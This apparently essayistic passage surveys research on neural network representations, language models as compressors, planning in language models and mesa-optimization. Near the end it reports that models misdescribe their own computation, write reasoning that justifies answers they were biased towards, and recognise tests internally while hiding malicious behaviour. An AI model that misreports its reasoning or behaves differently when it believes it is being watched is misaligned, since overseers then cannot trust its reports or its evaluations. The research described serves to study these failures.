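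This advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry built into the network. The evolved skull network similarly kept the rest of the face intact while it was trained to open and close the mouth, but painting an X on one side damaged both the evolved and trained networks. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more.

Most of the targets came from varying the evolved networks' own weights, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make two new targets, a skull with a smaller nose and another with a differently shaped open mouth. The evolved network still forgot less, though some other targets made this way worked less well.

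The same data can also support more than one unified representation. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function is identical to a repeating triangle wave, but at x = 2 the absolute value is 2 and the wave is 0. A network trained on that range could represent either function perfectly and still be wrong outside it, so a unified representation doesn't guarantee correct generalization.

### Do capable models converge?

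More optimistically, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that training on more data and more tasks leads different models to similar representations, and that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their measure compares which items two models treat as similar. For each picture in a collection, we find the ten other pictures whose activations are closest to its own in each model. If the two lists share four pictures, the overlap is 0.4. The alignment score is the average overlap across the collection. We can compare a vision model with a language model by giving one the pictures and the other their captions.

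Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement score was 0.16, which is far below the maximum of 1 but above the score of about 0.01 that two unrelated models would get by chance if each item were compared with 1,000 others.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Some training methods make the similarity between two observations, a and b, equal to

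log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))]

apart from a constant. Here P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If they do so eight times as often as chance would predict, the similarity is 3 bits. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so both models learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues did find better alignment with more detailed captions.

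Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence in practice. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They need the third reason because, as they acknowledge, models can give the same answers and still differ internally. The skull networks are an extreme example of this, but they are small and have only one task, and Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many tasks.

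### Chance similarity and shared neighbours

The evidence for convergence depends on how we measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can seem more alike by chance. Some measures give unrelated models higher scores when the models have more activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

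To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs and recalculated the scores. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses a finding that even the agreement about neighbours falls sharply in larger collections, and attributes at least part of the drop to using a fixed number of neighbours. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so a test on the larger collection requires agreement about much finer distinctions.

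Similarity may also come from the design of the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that training made them less similar. But the comparison used a measure of overall structure, the kind Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so it doesn't rule out convergence in which inputs the models represent as neighbours.

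*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if models converge on similar internal structures, this isn't enough to show that they represent the same reality, because they could have learned the same accidental correlations instead.

### Agreement is different from compactness

Two models with identical activations need not be compact, since both could store the same enormous table. Two networks could also use short but different methods, as some of the modular-addition networks did.

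The two absolute-value networks show why an alignment score can miss fracture. Both first compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so their activations at that layer are identical and their alignment is perfect. The score compares only activations, but the fracture is in the weights that use them, where one network stores the slope once and the other stores it twice.

The argument from many tasks has the same limitation. Each new task may rule out some representations, but those that remain could all be large. An agent with more goals may need more information, even if it stores that information efficiently. Only the argument from simplicity gives a reason to expect representations to be compact as well as to agree, and it depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions.

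Kumar et al. and Huh et al. could therefore both be right. Large models might be converging on which things they represent as similar, while each computes those similarities with a lot of duplicated machinery.

### Real but fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) takes an intermediate position. Freeborn says a system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject, and makes reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it allows a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often have some.

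But he argues that this understanding is usually fractured. The network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject, and it relies on many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

He trained one of his networks on 262,144 points from a landscape defined by a short formula with a wave, a peak and a crater. The network has 697 adjustable numbers, about 376 times fewer than the training values, so it is compact compared with memorisation. But it approximates the smooth landscape by joining flat pieces. The formula's waves continue forever, while a network with finitely many flat pieces eventually stops bending, so its predictions fail far enough outside the training range.

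Freeborn's account explains how a network can find real regularities without finding the shortest or most general way to express them. Kumar and colleagues' trained skull network may have done something similar, since it can have far fewer weights than the picture has numbers, even though it doesn't represent the two sides as one pattern. Freeborn's standard for understanding is deliberately modest, and critics could reasonably want more than compression and reliable prediction.

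## Large language models

Large language models handle a much wider range of tasks than the networks in the earlier cases, although most of their training is on one task, predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. They are the most important test of whether general ability produces compact internal representations. They are also the hardest to study, because nobody has a full list of what they have learned.

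### Turning predictions into a smaller file

As with the taxi routes, recording a word takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If a model gives the first word of a message a probability of 1/2, the second 1/8 and the third 1/4, the words take 1, 3 and 2 bits, or 6 in total.

A standard method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this total. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the segment for the actual word, divides that segment among the possible second words in the same way, and so on. After three words the remaining segment is 1/64 of the line, and seven binary digits are enough to identify it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words. The encoded message is less than two bits longer than the total, however many words it contains.

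Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how well such models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale images and recorded speech. They tested Chinchilla, a family of language models trained mainly on text, and much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, with LZMA2, an ordinary compression program, for comparison.

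| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model than its table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, the model beats PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, since the model can pick up regularities from earlier in each 2,048-byte piece. The small transformer more than doubles the size of the same files, but it differs from Chinchilla in its training data as well as its size.

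Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its score on text may partly reflect passages stored in its weights, which is one reason to count the weights as well.

### Why good compression doesn't make a model small

At two bytes per weight, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it along with a one-gigabyte file would make the total about 140 times as large as the original. The model saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so if these rates held for other text, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before the savings exceeded its own size. It would need about 4,600 gigabytes to produce a smaller total than the one-billion-weight version, because the extra 69 billion weights save only another 3 points.

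*Know Your Limits* (2025) calls large language models by far the most effective compressors of language today, but any such ranking depends on whether the compressed size includes the compressor itself. The training loss doesn't include the model's size, so a larger model scores better whenever its predictions improve at all.

When Delétang and colleagues included the weights in their comparison of small transformers, each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which extra weights added more to the total description length than they saved by compressing the text better. This best size grew with the amount of text, so a larger model can be the right choice for more data even if we choose strictly by total description length. This fits the finding of Urdshals and colleagues that Pythia models became harder to compress as they trained.

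The weights don't compress well either. Two standard compression programs reduced a transformer with 38 million weights only to 92.2% and 89.1% of its size. But these figures are upper limits on the compressed size, and a sender can avoid transmitting the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a passage using the network's predictions, then both train their copies on that passage before moving to the next. The total description length is the length of the training script plus the network's loss on each passage when it was encoded. Large networks give shorter totals by this method, though it requires far more computation. Like the program that could regenerate the taxi network, the method gives a short description of the weights but doesn't show whether the mechanisms inside are tidy.

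### One procedure or many skills

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory essay, uses "compact" in another sense, to mean "not made of many distinct parts". Under its compact hypothesis, a single kind of optimizer works efficiently on most real-world problems. Under its ensemble hypothesis, general ability comes from combining many narrow optimizers, or from producing new ones when needed. Getting better at prediction in one field should help in many others if the compact hypothesis is right, whereas most improvements should stay in the field where the system learned them if the ensemble hypothesis is right.

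The essay's main evidence for the ensemble hypothesis is the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the reverse effect. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But people born blind can use their visual cortex to read braille, which suggests a flexible way of learning underneath the specialised parts.

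The essay also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whichever box we open first holds a prize in four of the eight. Similarly, no program can compress every file, and the largest Chinchilla model made random data slightly bigger.

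Real problems have regularities, so these theorems don't rule out a compact general method. The essay suggests that the more regularity there is to exploit, the more compact the best method will be. One reader doubted this, giving the example of a search for high ground on a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. A search method would have plenty to exploit there, but it would have to treat each spike separately.

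The same reader described a system with a general process for building special-purpose ones, and the essayist replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis meant. On that reading, both hypotheses fit much of the same evidence, because a short learning procedure can build an enormous collection of skills. Training a language model, for example, uses a short script and a lot of text to produce many gigabytes of weights. The remaining dispute is over how much the skills in those weights have in common.

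Neural networks do seem to reuse some parts across tasks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an image classifier that uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59, and found an internal signal for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The signal was also active when the model processed astronomical tables and journal citations where the next number depended on such a sum. But this reusable part covers only one entry in an addition table, and the model needs many such entries.

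### What shrinking a model can show

If a model's abilities depended on a small amount of shared machinery, we might expect to be able to shrink it considerably. We can test this by pruning the model, which means removing weights, and then measuring what it can still do. If it keeps the measured abilities, the number of remaining weights is an upper limit on how many those abilities need. A model that loses them is harder to interpret because, as Bushnaq told Vendrov, a network can have spare directions without having any weights we can delete.

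Distillation trains a small model to copy a larger one's outputs. If it works, the copied behaviour has a fairly short description, but the larger model may still produce that behaviour in a more complicated way than necessary. The final block of the Sokoban network did this, since a tiny read-out could usually choose the same move.

A newer model may also match an older one's test score with fewer weights. This shows that the score didn't require the older model's size, but the improvement could come from better data, longer training, distillation or leaked test questions. Models with the same score can also have different abilities. Suppose the older model has stored a million facts and the test covers only well-known ones. The newer model could match its score by storing only the 100,000 best-known facts, with a tenth of the storage, without having learned any rule that replaces the other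 900,000. To find out whether this has happened, we would have to test rare facts and unusual skills too.

As a rough comparison, the Chinchilla model with one billion weights compresses the text to 11.3% of its original size, and the model with 70 billion compresses it only to 8.3%. We would expect this pattern if text contained some widely useful regularities and a very long list of specific facts, but diminishing returns from almost any kind of learning would look much the same.

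### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, although a model that writes one token at a time could improvise by waiting until then. Researchers gave the model a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and its next line ended with "a starving rabbit".

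At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its activations contained signals for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model was using the planned word to compose the line. The researchers found such signals in about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed signals in the others, or the model may not always plan.

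In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. They then added this difference to the activations at a single position near the end of a new first line.

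The models usually switched to the new rhyme, and the earlier words changed too. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "where true joy will sing", but when the experimenters steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". The experimenters then removed the first line and the final word and asked the models to complete what was left. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this sort of planning is universal in language models with at least a billion weights.

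The switch in rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. Most of the models responded only to edits at the last word of the first line, and such an edit could work by making the model treat "wing" as if it were "light". Replacing the word in the prompt would also change the rhyme, even in a model that never planned. The changes in the earlier words are better evidence.

### How common planning is

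Nainani and colleagues use a stricter test. A signal counts as a plan only if it points to a particular future word and if suppressing it changes the next token, removes the future word, and changes something in between. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No signal passed the test. The signals for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have produced that word without planning it.

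The same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value, and the sort command needed a 1 near its end. A signal for that 1 was active when the model wrote a comma much earlier. When the experimenters suppressed the signal, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model improvised in other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same task.

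*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily probes can mislead about planning. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the new one in up to 63% of attempts, though the estimate comes from only five pairs of poems. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which had information about the rhyme at the line break but continued to rely on the rhyming word itself.

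A model can still plan by attending to that word while it composes the line, so these results mainly show where the information is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) directly tested whether a planned word shapes the words before it. They had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model must already represent "accountant" when it chooses "an" over "a".

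The smallest models always favored "a" over "an". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Signals for the planned word helped produce the article. Switching these signals off made the models worse at choosing "an". Making the signals five times stronger corrected many mistakes, even in models that usually failed.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in rhyming couplets, however. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words the models wrote before the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, but they removed the first line in their test, while Hanna and Ameisen left it in place, where the model could still use it to find a rhyme.

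Both teams found that the mechanisms differ between tasks. In one model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering rhymes to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning abilities as piecemeal. They think models learn to plan for a particular kind of task when doing so reduces the loss enough to justify the weights required, so they learn to plan for common tasks first. This supports the accumulated-skills side of the dispute, at least for planning in models of this size.

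Researchers may also be looking for planning where it is easiest to see. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small transformers for signals clear enough to locate a plan and found them only for rhymes, not for code or cooking. It notes that the models might still plan in those areas in ways that are harder to detect.

### A small set of unspoken words

Work on a larger model, however, suggests that different skills may share something. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a method for finding activations that make a model more likely to produce particular words, now or later. The method estimates how a small change in the activations at each layer affects every later output, and averages the result over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one context.

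When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the method detected "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few of these word representations are strongly active at once, and most of what the model represents lies outside the set. Yet the network's weights read from and write to these representations more widely than others. When the whole set was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

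This resembles the reader's general process with many special-purpose ones around it, but a shared format does not imply a shared procedure. The method also finds only concepts that match a single token, so it would miss any shared representation without a matching token.

### Search during training

The training run meets the internal-search definition, since gradient descent is a standard example of internal search. It also reaches a low loss from many random starting points, as the outcome definition requires, and we can predict its course well by assuming that it will lower the loss. This does not make the finished model an optimizer. Even *Deep learning as program synthesis*, which compares training to a search for programs, accepts that gradient descent works nothing like testing programs one by one.

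The kind of training may affect whether a model learns to plan. When a model trains on existing text, it makes each prediction from the correct preceding words. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", training supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own writing creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

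### Search in a single pass

For each token, a language model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system which takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues cite this argument and reply that simpler, heuristic planning is still possible, and that a rhyme doesn't require much more.

"Rabbit" and "habit" look like two candidates, and suppressing one leads the model to use the other. Under the internal-search definition, the model would also have to score them by an objective. The experiments don't identify anything that does this, and a model that simply selected the word with the strongest signal from a list of associated words would behave similarly. The evidence for search is weaker than for the Sokoban network, where researchers could trace in the weights how paths are extended and rejected.

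The evidence is mixed on whether the model meets the outcome definition. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still found a rhyme, which looks like recovery from interference. But when they inserted a signal for "green" in a poem where it didn't rhyme, the model often ended the line with "green" anyway. Under the goal-description definition, "it is trying to rhyme" is a useful description of the larger models, although the 14-billion-weight Qwen-3 model produces an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time.

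### Search in written reasoning

A model can get around the limit on a single pass by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. Asked for two whole numbers with a sum of 19 and a product of 84, it might write that 6 and 14 have the right product but add up to 20, then try 7 and 12, find that they meet both conditions, and stop. The text contains candidates, a test and a choice. If we count the text as part of the system, and the model actually uses it to reach the answer, the process meets the internal-search definition even if no single pass contains a search.

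The objective comes from the prompt, so a new problem gives the system a new objective without changing its weights. This makes the combination of model and text much more retargetable than the Sokoban network or the networks that learned to fit lines. To apply the outcome definition, we could change a line of the working to "7 + 12 = 18". The system is robust in Flint's sense if it notices the error and still reaches the answer, rather than copying the error. Under the goal-description definition, the description "it is looking for numbers that satisfy both conditions" lets us predict when the system will stop writing, even if we can't predict which pairs it will try.

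All of this depends on whether the written steps do the work they appear to do.

### Whether the writing reports the computation

In one simple case, Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of signals estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

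That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can mislead too. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues regard this as a form of planning, because the model must already represent the suggested answer when it writes the steps that lead to it. Text that looks like a search may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

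A model's output can also omit information that is present in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes behavioural tests in which a model's activations contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", even when its output gave no sign that it had recognised a test. Removing these signals sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour.

The same work gives some evidence that what models can say is connected to how they reason. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new signals from its activations largely undid the improvement.

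Written steps can also be necessary to a model's computation without reporting all of it. If a model can solve a long calculation only when it writes out the steps, some of the computation must pass through the text. To find out which steps matter, researchers can change one and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the error or never used that step, and researchers would also need to look at the model's activations to tell which.

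### Search by a surrounding program

A program can collect many answers from a language model, score them and keep the best. Suppose the model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is about 92%. With a perfect test for correct answers, the program would succeed at that rate without any change to the model's weights.

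The result depends on how accurate the test is. If it accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones, 50 attempts produce on average 2.5 accepted answers that are correct and about one that is wrong. Only about 72% of the accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts doesn't improve that share.

The whole program meets the internal-search definition, as Leela's full engine does, and it can meet the outcome definition on problems where the model alone usually fails. When passing the test differs from being correct, the program is better described as finding answers that pass the test. But if people wrote the program, it isn't a mesa-optimizer, and we can't infer from its success whether the model itself searches.

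That conclusion is less clear when the model writes and runs the search program itself. The search then takes place outside the weights, but the model may have chosen both the candidates and the scoring rule. This search makes the model a mesa-optimizer only if we count the code as part of the model. Yet training has produced a system that sets up a search whenever it has the tools to run one.
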